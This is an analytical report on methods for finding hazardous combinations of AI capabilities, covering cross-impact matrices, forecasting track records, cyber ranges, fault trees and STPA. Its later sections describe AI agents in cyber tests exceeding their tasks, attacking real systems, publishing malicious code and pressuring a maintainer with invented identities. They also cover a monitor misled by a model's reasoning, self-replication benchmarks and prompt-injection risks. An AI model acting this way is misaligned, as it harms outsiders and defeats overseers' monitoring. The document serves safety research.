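The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the earlier set of scenarios. It makes job losses a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six, and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Using only the two extremes of each would give 64 combinations, and using all five scores would give 15,625. The office says its methodology is unchanged but doesn't describe listing and filtering these combinations again. It kept many of the earlier themes, rewrote the scenarios, and added one called Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. The office therefore appears to have chosen the new set by hand, building on the earlier search.

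The office also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although capability and use could diverge. A search for hazards should include cases where they do. For instance, a government might see little AI in everyday use while a small group of attackers uses a very capable system.

The office still treats capability as a single axis, even though it describes progress as "jagged". In Slow Burn, one of the two scenarios with the lowest capability score, AI systems already outperform experts in cybersecurity, and hostile states use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters. The scenario presents AI-enabled cyberattacks and persuasion as separate problems and includes no attack that combines them.

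### The search for a matrix of AI capabilities

Five searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no matrix whose rows are AI capabilities in papers from 2025 onwards. The searches covered cross-impact matrices of AI capabilities, capability combinations and thresholds, CIB and AI, matrices of interacting risks, and morphological analysis of AI risk. They did not cover the websites of companies, evaluators or governments, where such an analysis may exist, and a company could also have an unpublished one.

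*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to plan government responses to AI crises. It covers four threats, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no factors within each threat. The capabilities in its matrix are things a government can do in a crisis, such as containing a model that is already in use, rather than AI capabilities. In a pilot with 13 of 65 such capabilities, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. Defenders' capabilities therefore also matter in combination, since a single gap could make the whole response fail. This result is tentative because at most two people rated each capability.

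*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI to fill in a CIB matrix about German and European climate and energy policy. Five simulated experts debate the topic, then agree on a score and a confidence level for every cell. The same method could produce a first draft of a matrix about AI capabilities, subject to the checks on language models described earlier.

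Other researchers have called for attention to combined capabilities but have not set out a matrix. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model with detailed knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which becomes much riskier if it can work with a second model that can plan an attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that several moderate abilities may be enough to create a hazard when a suitable workflow combines them. Thresholds set at a high level for each ability would miss that case.

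Choosing the rows of a matrix is difficult because, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), there is no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, what smaller abilities they consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Any matrix is therefore provisional, but one can still be made. The nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 would need 72 judgments about how each affects each of the others, fewer than the 92 ratings in the survey of 14 descriptors.

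Another reason may be that risk researchers have preferred to start from a specific harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how a given level of AI performance would change each number in a risk scenario, such as the probability that one step of an attack succeeds. They consider what broader capabilities a model that can do a particular benchmark task would probably have. Their estimates may therefore include the effects of combined capabilities, but nobody can tell from them how much each capability contributed.

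Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe the method closest to a capability matrix in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They criticise developers' safety frameworks for overlooking interactions between capabilities, and provide a workbook that takes assessors through a long list of an AI system's "aspects", including its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access. Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In a separate step, they examine how the risks from one aspect might amplify those from another.

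Raising one aspect at a time works well when a system is one step away from a hazard. In the earlier example of an attack that needs three capabilities, if a system had two of them, assessors would find the danger when they imagined adding the third. If it had only one, adding either of the others alone would not reveal the danger. The separate step on interactions might not help either, because it starts from the risks that each aspect poses by itself.

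## The track record outside AI

A forecasting method can succeed in at least four ways. Its probabilities can be accurate, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. It can identify a combination of developments that later occurs. It can reveal a kind of future missing from existing scenarios. Or its users can find it helpful. Analysts have used cross-impact and consistency methods for half a century, but most of the evidence for them is approval from users, which is the weakest sign that a method could identify a real hazard.

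### The CIA's forecast for Rhodesia

In 1973 William Colby, then director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told the agency to experiment with unfamiliar methods of political analysis. Richards Heuer headed the unit that did this work. The unit first tried cross-impact analysis on Rhodesia, where a white minority government was fighting a guerrilla war (Heuer, 1978, *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*).

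Heuer reports that the technique was "very well received by the country analysts", but he gives neither the forecast nor any comparison with events. The analysts could not yet have known whether the method had worked. Frank Moritz presented the project at a conference in March 1977, and it later became a chapter of *Quantitative Approaches to Political Intelligence* (Heuer, 1979). The war did not end until December 1979, with the Lancaster House Agreement, and Robert Mugabe won the election of 1980, according to Grey Dynamics' *The Rhodesian Bush War & Intelligence Operations*.

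Their approval may not even have been specific to cross-impact analysis. Heuer writes that country analysts were typically sceptical of the unit's proposals or hostile to them, but typically decided afterwards that the work had been interesting and worth doing.

The unit tested another method more rigorously, to see whether political scientist Ted Gurr's model of political violence could predict changes in the potential for violence. Panels of experts estimated eighteen variables for each important political group in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia, and updated their estimates every month for six months. The results were mixed, and Heuer concluded that the model needed considerable rebuilding, a less favorable verdict than the one on Rhodesia.

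Another US agency relied on approval. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentage probabilities to some of its reports in January 1976. At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they had more confidence in the agency's judgment as a result, so the agency extended the practice. But that added confidence was justified only if the percentages were accurate, which a survey of readers cannot establish.

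Later writers can mistake a first use of a method for evidence that it works. In his 1979 thesis on decisions in a crisis, Schindler listed "demonstrated applications", including the CIA's, among his reasons for choosing cross-impact analysis. He also warned that a final judgment had to wait for data from experiments or real use. One test he proposed was to compare experts' estimates from before and after a policy was introduced. This would not have supplied such data, because it would measure how the experts' opinions had changed, and those opinions could be wrong both times.

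### Old matrices that analysts could still score

In 1974 the French consultancy SEMA carried out a cross-impact study for the Paris airport authority on events that could affect its air traffic up to 1990. Gordon lists the study as a sample application in his 1994 guide, four years after the period ended, but he reports neither its forecasts nor what happened. He also reports no outcomes for his other samples, which include a 1977 French study of nuclear power and a study of Canada's softwood lumber industry. The lumber study compared three strategies for investing in technology and recommended a mixture of new processes and new products.

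The experts in these old studies made their judgments before the events, so anyone with the original matrices could score those judgments today without the experts' hindsight affecting them. An analyst would have to include every surviving matrix, because authors may have published the ones that seemed most successful.

Some old matrices would be too vague to score. Gordon's example about the chemical industry includes "increased governmental intervention" in innovation, without specifying how much intervention counts. The probabilities are for the year 2000 in the text but 1985 in the matrix heading, presumably because he had updated an older example. These faults hardly matter in a teaching example, but nobody could score a real forecast that had them.

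Even a precise matrix can be compared with only one history. Ten events have 1,024 possible combined outcomes, and only one occurs. In the earlier simulation of three AI capabilities, all three arrived together in 4.2% of plays, compared with 2% if they had been independent. If 4.2% were right, an analyst would need about 320 independent cases of the same kind to expect evidence favouring it over 2% by 20 to 1. Pairs are easier to test. In the simulation, autonomy and cyber skill had a 30% chance of arriving together, compared with 20% under independence, and just over 100 cases would be enough to distinguish those figures by the same standard.

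The accuracy of cross-impact probabilities therefore remains largely unknown. Gordon called the supposed advantage of conditional judgments unproved, and in 2023 Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. Gordon also suggested that future research examine whether breaking a forecast into conditional judgments makes those judgments easier or more accurate. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking one group for the probability of an event directly, calculating it from another group's conditional answers, and scoring both when the deadline arrives.

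### A gap in the climate panel's scenarios

The best evidence for cross-impact balances concerns a gap in existing scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emissions scenarios based on four main storylines. Each storyline described how society might develop, and modellers translated it into numbers. Researchers usually wrote such storylines through group discussion, without formally checking that the assumptions fitted together.

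Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used CIB to supply that check in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They scored the consistency of each of the four storylines. They also generated a very large number of other combinations of assumptions and ranked them by consistency, to look for kinds of future that the IPCC had neglected. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented one type of future with highly carbon-intensive development.

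In one variant of the earlier CIB example, the two consistent configurations were low autonomy with weak safeguards and high autonomy with strong safeguards. If a government had published only low-autonomy scenarios, comparing them with the CIB results would show that the second configuration was missing.

This result is encouraging for a hazard search because the neglected future was harmful, and the scenarios came from a prominent international body and were already widely used. It shows that a systematic search can find something that a capable group has given too little attention. But such a gap depends on the scores in the matrix, and other experts might score the influences differently and find another gap or none.

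Emissions since 2000 cannot show whether Schweizer and Kriegler were right, because the scenarios run to 2100 and a consistent future is not necessarily likely. The re-analysis also appeared twelve years after the scenarios, so the analysts who scored the influences could have drawn on what had happened since. The re-analysis would count as a successful forecast only if they had used only what people knew in 2000.

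Later research on CIB relies more on users' opinions. In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) collected researchers' statements about the method from 13 reports and sorted them into seven kinds of strength and seven kinds of challenge. These statements can help a team decide whether it can manage a CIB study, but they are weaker evidence that the method finds the right futures, especially as Weimer-Jehle invented CIB and several of his co-authors had used it in their own studies.

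Better coverage, one of the claimed strengths, is easier to check. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues also compared 16 energy studies that combined storylines with models. Most had five storylines or fewer, but one that used CIB had 1,725, with detailed analysis of four. A longer list is more likely to include a rare combination. However, all 1,725 storylines came from one set of descriptors and scores, so they could all omit the same thing.

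### What scoring has taught other forecasters

The lack of accuracy tests extends well beyond these methods. Thomas Scherer of the US think tank fp21 reviewed more than 100 books and articles for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*. He found strong evidence for forecasting by trained people and for statistical prediction, but little for "foresight", which includes building scenarios and scanning for early signs of change. He doesn't discuss cross-impact analysis by name, but the studies he reviews show how people in the wider field evaluate their own work.

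Foresight teams usually evaluate their work by counting publications, asking participants whether they were satisfied, and looking for mentions in policy documents. In 2009, a project for the European Union identified 370 issues that might affect EU policies, and 270 outside experts rated them for relevance, novelty and probability. The experts thought that surveillance sensors were likely to be widespread by 2020 and that a major war by then was unlikely. Because these ratings had a deadline, they can be scored against what happened, at least roughly. An early assessment of the project instead reported that participants were satisfied, that the recommendations had been useful in discussions, and that a European Commission document had cited the final report.

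Participants can also be satisfied with an exercise that has little practical effect. A year after a scenario workshop on farming in Mali, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers found no obvious changes in policy. Participants in a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health service said twenty years later that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them.

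One study assessed how much foresight 70 companies needed and how much they practised in 2008, then looked at their profits in 2015. Companies whose practice matched their needs averaged 16% profitability, compared with 10% for those that did one level too little or too much. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, though well-run companies may be better at both foresight and making money. The study also cannot show whether any particular method found the right threats.

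In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, organisers can ask thousands of questions with clear deadlines and score every answer, so researchers have been able to learn what improves accuracy. In one study of geopolitical forecasts, untrained people beat random guessing by 36%, and people with an hour of training beat it by 41%. Delphi also improves accuracy, but only about as much as other ways of organising a group, most of which are quicker. A team that chooses Delphi for a cross-impact matrix should have a reason besides accuracy, such as keeping senior members from dominating.

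Researchers have scored intelligence analysts in the same way. An article in the magazine Policy Options reports that events to which analysts gave about a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time, and that the analysts' main fault was slight underconfidence. But *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) reports that many people in intelligence agencies resist such measurement and prefer to have reviewers criticise the analysis. Reviewers can catch bad reasoning but can't tell how often well-reasoned forecasts turn out to be wrong.

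fp21 describes two projects that are good examples of how to test a hazard search. The CIA's Political Instability Task Force built a statistical model from data for 1955 to 1994, then applied it to the next ten years. The model used only four factors: type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination. When the fifth of countries at highest risk were treated as those the model had warned about, it correctly identified 86% of cases of instability and 81% of cases of continued stability.

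Even with those figures, the model would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases end in instability. The model would catch 17 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 19% of the other 980 cases, or 186. Only about one warning in twelve would be right. That rate might be acceptable if each warning only prompted a closer look, but not if it stopped a company from releasing a product.

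When other researchers applied the same model to 2005–2014, it predicted only 35% of the cases of instability, apparently because the causes had changed. A cross-impact matrix could also go out of date, and sooner if it covers a fast-moving technology, so one good result would not justify using it for a decade.

The second project, the US Defense Department's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, was right more than 90% of the time for every kind of instability it covered. But for rare events such as rebellions, assuming that each country would stay as it was the year before was also right more than 90% of the time. This assumption could not predict any of the changes, while the project's best model predicted 56% of them. A hazard search needs a similar comparison because most combinations are harmless, so a method that never warned of anything would usually be right.

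Accurate forecasts may also go unused. After a large forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, researchers found almost no sign that analysts had used even the most accurate forecasts in their reports. User approval therefore matters as well as accuracy, because a warning can't help decision-makers who ignore it.

### Can a method that only explores be wrong?

Practitioners often reply that foresight explores what may happen and does not predict what will. Scherer quotes a review as saying that "foresight cannot predict the future nor reduce uncertainty." This is a fair defence of many planning exercises, which can be useful even if no scenario comes true in detail. For example, the US Coast Guard's scenario planning in 1998 helped it to adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The defence also holds for CIB in one respect, because the method produces no probabilities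 and it would be wrong to score it as if it did.

A team that explores combinations in search of hazards also tells people which ones deserve attention and, by implication, which ones they can safely neglect. An analyst can count the hits, misses and false alarms for its list, much as a hospital can for disease screening. Screening doesn't predict when a patient will fall ill, but the hospital can still count the cases it missed and the healthy people it recalled.

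The list must have a fixed length, or the test will be too easy. In the earlier consistency analysis grid, the 90 configurations left after the logical deletion included every one that could lead to extortion. A team could have caught all of those by flagging all 90, but that would have told decision-makers almost nothing.

### A retrospective test

Analysts can test a forecasting method without waiting years for the results by going back to an earlier date and using only what people knew then. For combinations of AI capabilities, the test could run as follows.

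1. Choose a cutoff date and a test period, such as 31 December 2023 and the three years after it.
2. Give the forecasting team only documents from before the cutoff. The team chooses the descriptors, makes the pairwise judgments and flags a fixed number of combinations as dangerous.
3. Lock the list, along with the rules for deciding what counts as a match.
4. Ask a second team, which has not seen the list, to collect incidents and test results from the period. It records which combinations AI systems reached, and which of those caused harm or proved capable of it in a controlled test.
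5. Compare the two records and count the hits, misses and false alarms.
6. Repeat the comparison for other methods that had the same documents, the same number of working hours and the same length of list.

The second step is the hardest, because experts cannot forget what they know. Anyone who follows AI may remember the 2025 extortion campaign and let it influence their ratings of autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion. A matrix from before the cutoff would avoid the problem, if one exists. People from outside the field could work from a file of old documents, though they would lack an expert's background. A language model could also make the judgments if all its training data, including any used in later updates, came from before the cutoff. Such a model would be weaker than current ones, so a poor result might be due to the model rather than the method.

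The choice of descriptors needs the same discipline. The list of nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023 would be a legitimate starting point for a cutoff at the end of that year, but a list written today would probably be influenced by later incidents. For the same reason, the second team must collect every incident that meets its rules, not just the ones that made combination hazards famous.

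The count should exclude combinations that no AI system reached, because flagging one is neither a hit nor a false alarm. The controlled tests in the fourth step matter because developers may have prevented the harm, perhaps in response to a similar warning. Without those tests, a warning that led developers to prevent harm would look like a false alarm.

As an invented example, suppose AI systems reached 30 of the 90 configurations during the test period. Six of the 30 proved dangerous, and the forecasting team had flagged 12 of the 30.

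| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 hits | 2 misses |
| Not dangerous | 8 false alarms | 16 correctly left out |

The team found two thirds of the dangerous configurations, and a third of its flags were right. But someone who flagged 12 of the 30 at random would find at least four of the six dangerous ones 15% of the time. If three independent tests all gave the same result, the chance of doing as well overall by luck would fall to about 1%. The test would therefore need to be repeated with several cutoff dates or in several fields, and the test periods should not overlap, so that no incident is counted more than once.

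Random choice is also too weak a baseline. The most important comparison is with similar experts who spend the same time discussing hazards and then write a list without a matrix. If their list is as good, the pairwise judgments did not improve the search, although they may still help document the reasoning. A second useful baseline is a rule that flags any system with one very high capability. Consistency and cross-impact methods would need to find hazards that this rule misses, since the main reason to use these methods is to identify hazards from combinations of moderate capabilities.

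The test can also score the probabilities from a cross-impact matrix. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. The analyst should compare the matrix with a forecast that multiplies the experts' probabilities for the single events. Both forecasts start from the same expectations about each capability, so any difference comes from the judgments about how the capabilities affect one another.

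Researchers could test one part of the method sooner in a field where the answers already exist. The antibiotic experiments described earlier measured more than 1,500 combinations of three drugs. A panel could see the results for single drugs and pairs, flag the triples it expected to behave unusually, and immediately check its list against the measurements. This would show how well people can predict triples from accurate information about pairs, though not how well they can foresee new technology. A panel that failed this test would be unlikely to do better when working from guesses about AI.

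## Other ways of finding dangerous combinations

Testers, incident investigators and safety engineers also find dangerous combinations, usually without asking anyone to rate pairs. A panel with a matrix could have named some of these combinations earlier, but others depended on conditions it would probably not have listed.

### Tests of a complete attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a company network called The Last Ones that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Both require a model to chain different capabilities over a long sequence of actions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the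 first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10.

Those networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, follows many standard security practices and has no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

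In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested two of the same models on separate tasks, which allows a rough comparison between the parts of an attack and the whole.

| Model | Separate network-attack tasks | Separate tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | Complete Zero Energy range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 11 of 11 completed runs |

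GPT-5.6 Sol was only 6 and 15 points behind on the separate tasks, yet it never completed the range. Small differences in success at each step can make a large difference over a long chain. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row, with one try at each and the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 90%, the model has a 3% chance of finishing. At 95% it has a 19% chance, and at 99% a 72% chance. A developer who watched only the separate scores would see little change while the chance of a complete attack rose from 3% to 72%.

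Real models can retry a step or look for another route, so they don't follow this formula exactly. Average progress can also be misleading about how often a model finishes. When NIST tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average but finished only one attempt in ten.

People could suspect without a matrix that cyber skill and autonomy would be dangerous together, because OpenAI's safety framework already mentioned the pair. The cyber test showed that GPT-6.2 Astra had both. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the test range to remain unbeaten for a lot longer.

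The Zero Energy network had no users to deceive, so it cannot reveal hazards that depend on persuasion. It also had no security staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of detection-avoidance tasks and did not break into fully hardened targets. Against alert defenders, its weaker skill at avoiding detection might determine whether an attack succeeds.

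Whole-task tests can, however, find combinations with too many parts for any panel to find. A system with 20 relevant features, for example, has 15,504 possible sets of five. In another project, AISI had models examine a real computing system. For under £150 in model usage, one model found five separate steps that together let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route afterwards but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

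### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

Some tasks are too dangerous to run from start to finish, so testers measure the parts instead. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), an AISI benchmark, takes this approach to self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Its twenty groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's systems, starting the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there.

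The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions counted. These scores give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts can reach 50%. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. Those models could do many of the parts but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

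If a model had an independent 50% chance in each area, it would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all four. But RepliBench contains no result for the whole task, so its conclusion about self-replication is a judgment about how the parts combine. That judgment could overestimate a model's ability if the model fails to coordinate skills it has, or underestimate it if the model finds a way to manage without a skill it lacks, for example by paying a person to help.

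An analyst could have entered the same four areas in a matrix. The difficult step was recognising that self-replication needs all of them, and Black and colleagues had to do that before writing any tasks. The benchmark measures how capable a model is in each area, which a panel would otherwise have to guess. It misses any route to self-replication that does not pass through its four areas.

### A cyber test that reached real people

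In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's cyber tests combined autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion without anyone asking it to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

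The agents' actual task was to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

A panel that knew about the 2025 extortion campaign could have flagged this combination, since both involve the same three capabilities. But the panel would probably have imagined a criminal giving the orders. In the case that occurred, a government tester set a legitimate task. An analyst who assumes a malicious user throughout to save effort, as suggested earlier for the five-descriptor grid, would leave that case out.

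### What caused Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of them in July. In every case, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

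Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model entered an outside system and stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

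Anthropic replayed parts of the records with changes and built simulated versions of the events, which helps separate the causes. Only the first two conditions in the table are capabilities.

| Condition | Evidence about its role |
|---|---|
| Cyber skill | The models needed it to enter real systems, but skill alone did not make them attack. In a simulation with deliberately easy break-ins, none of the current models attacked the outside company. A version trained to cheat at its tasks did so in 38% of runs. |
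| Autonomy | Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work without a person. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came just before the next step, but in 40% if it came three steps earlier. |
| Network access | Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. |
| Stated belief in a simulation | Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. |
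| Missing safeguards | Anthropic's filters for cyber requests would have blocked the three incidents that it studied in depth. |

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be real.

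Anthropic also replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its test environment about 45% of the time. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was a permitted target. So a model could attack without believing it was in a simulation, though that belief may have made an attack more likely.

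The stated belief also weakened a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The monitor caught the Opus 4.7 incident with the reasoning included.

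The five-descriptor grid contains the central combination of high autonomy, high cyber skill, wide access and weak safeguards. But the panel in that example ruled out pairing high cyber skill with weak safeguards, even though developers routinely test their models under those conditions. A panel that trusted the test's instructions would also have rated access as narrow, and few panels would have listed a model's beliefs about its surroundings as a descriptor.

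Investigators can only study incidents that somebody notices. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident. A second search of about 481 million found no further cases of similar severity. Incident reports also give little information about how often the same conditions occur harmlessly, so they are more useful for identifying a dangerous combination than for measuring its risk.

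### Rules about which permissions an agent may hold

Software designers already have a simple rule against one dangerous combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving an AI agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out.

Each of these features is ordinary. An email assistant, for instance, may read incoming messages, search its owner's files and send replies. The combination is dangerous because language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in the text they read. A stranger's message could therefore cause the assistant to send out private files. Removing any one of the three features would prevent this particular theft.

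Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) generalises the idea. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent or some other reliable check must approve its actions. A program can enforce the rule by counting how many of these properties an agent has.

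Pair ratings could not have produced this rule, because the rule allows every pair. A panel that considered each of the eight combinations of the three properties as a whole could have found the problem, but only if a member knew how language models treat instructions. Willison learned of the pattern from a series of reported flaws in commercial products.

Meta at first labelled every combination of two properties "safe". It changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data, for example by deleting something. A rule about three properties combined can thus lead people to overlook a harmful pair.

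The incidents show two more gaps in the rule. First, it is designed to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent, but nobody outside the tests sent Mythos 5 hidden instructions, so the rule does not address the cause of the model's behaviour. Second, two agents that each satisfy the rule could break it together, unless designers count across all agents that can exchange information. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

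### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one harmful event and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for a missile launch system. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. The tree can therefore directly represent an attack that autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion produce together.

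Suppose a severe attack can also happen if cyber skill is available and an employee helps from inside. The smallest sets of causes that lead to the attack, called minimal cut sets, are:

- autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion
- cyber skill and an inside helper

This example uses the earlier probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the three capabilities, and 5% for the helper. If all four are independent, the first set has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%, and the second 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. Both sets can occur together, so the probability of at least one is about 3.9%, slightly less than their sum. Cyber skill appears in both sets, so removing it prevents the attack by either route. Removing persuasion blocks only the first route and leaves a 2% risk.

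The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the causes are independent. In the earlier cross-impact simulation, links between the three capabilities roughly doubled the chance that all three would occur. An analyst could use a cross-impact matrix to estimate how likely causes are to occur together, and a fault tree to show which sets of causes lead to harm.

The tree still contains only the routes that somebody drew. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but cannot easily do the same with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways missing from the diagram. Before its July incident, for example, AISI had considered the risks of internet access but had not anticipated that an agent would use it to pressure strangers.

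### Harm without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends it for AI risks that arise from feedback and unforeseen interactions. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally works out what could cause that.

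STPA uses four standard questions about a command. The examples below apply them to cyber tests like AISI's.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Nobody is watching, so nobody stops a run after the agent contacts a stranger. |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | Staff open the internet to an agent with no limits on whom it may contact. |
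| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff stop the run only after an alert about data leaving the system. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff block the network after an alert but restore access before they have found the cause. |

The July incident suits this method because a search for broken parts would have missed some of the danger. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the barrier around its own systems held. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task within its limits, but agents also went too far in runs without that mistake.

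*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument about an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposed using STPA to derive rules that software can enforce, covering where an agent may send data and the order in which it may use its tools. Both papers are demonstrations, so they do not show how many real hazards STPA finds compared with other methods.

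STPA would have been a good way to examine Anthropic's monitor, because the analyst has to ask what could give a controller false information. A matrix shows the same problem only if somebody has already listed the model's stated beliefs and the monitor as descriptors. But STPA gives no probabilities, and it is less useful where nobody is in control, as with a model that anyone can download and run.

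### Choosing tests with a matrix

Whole-task tests give the best evidence about a combination, but testers can run only a few, so a panel could use a matrix to choose which ones. The most useful tests cover combinations that experts disagree about and that current or upcoming models could have. If the experts all consider the risk high, developers need safeguards more than another test.

For each combination, testers can change the conditions in which the model works. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one already inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Inside a closed environment, testers could vary six more conditions in the same way:

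- whether there are simulated employees to persuade
- whether an imitation internet is available
- whether defenders are watching
- whether the model's safeguards are on
- whether the task has a permitted solution
- whether the instructions call the exercise a simulation

Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The last two conditions would have helped cover that case.

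Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 versions of the test. The 13-test design mentioned earlier for ten inputs also works for six, and it includes every combination of settings for any three conditions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, running each of the 13 versions ten times would cost about $22,000 in model usage, compared with $108,000 for all 64. The panel could add any four-way combination it considers especially dangerous.

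Ten runs may be too few to find rare behaviour. In AISI's July test, agents went beyond their task in 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 but only 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the lower rate, ten runs would miss the behaviour about 75% of the time. A hundred runs of each version would miss it about 6% of the time and raise the total cost to $218,000.

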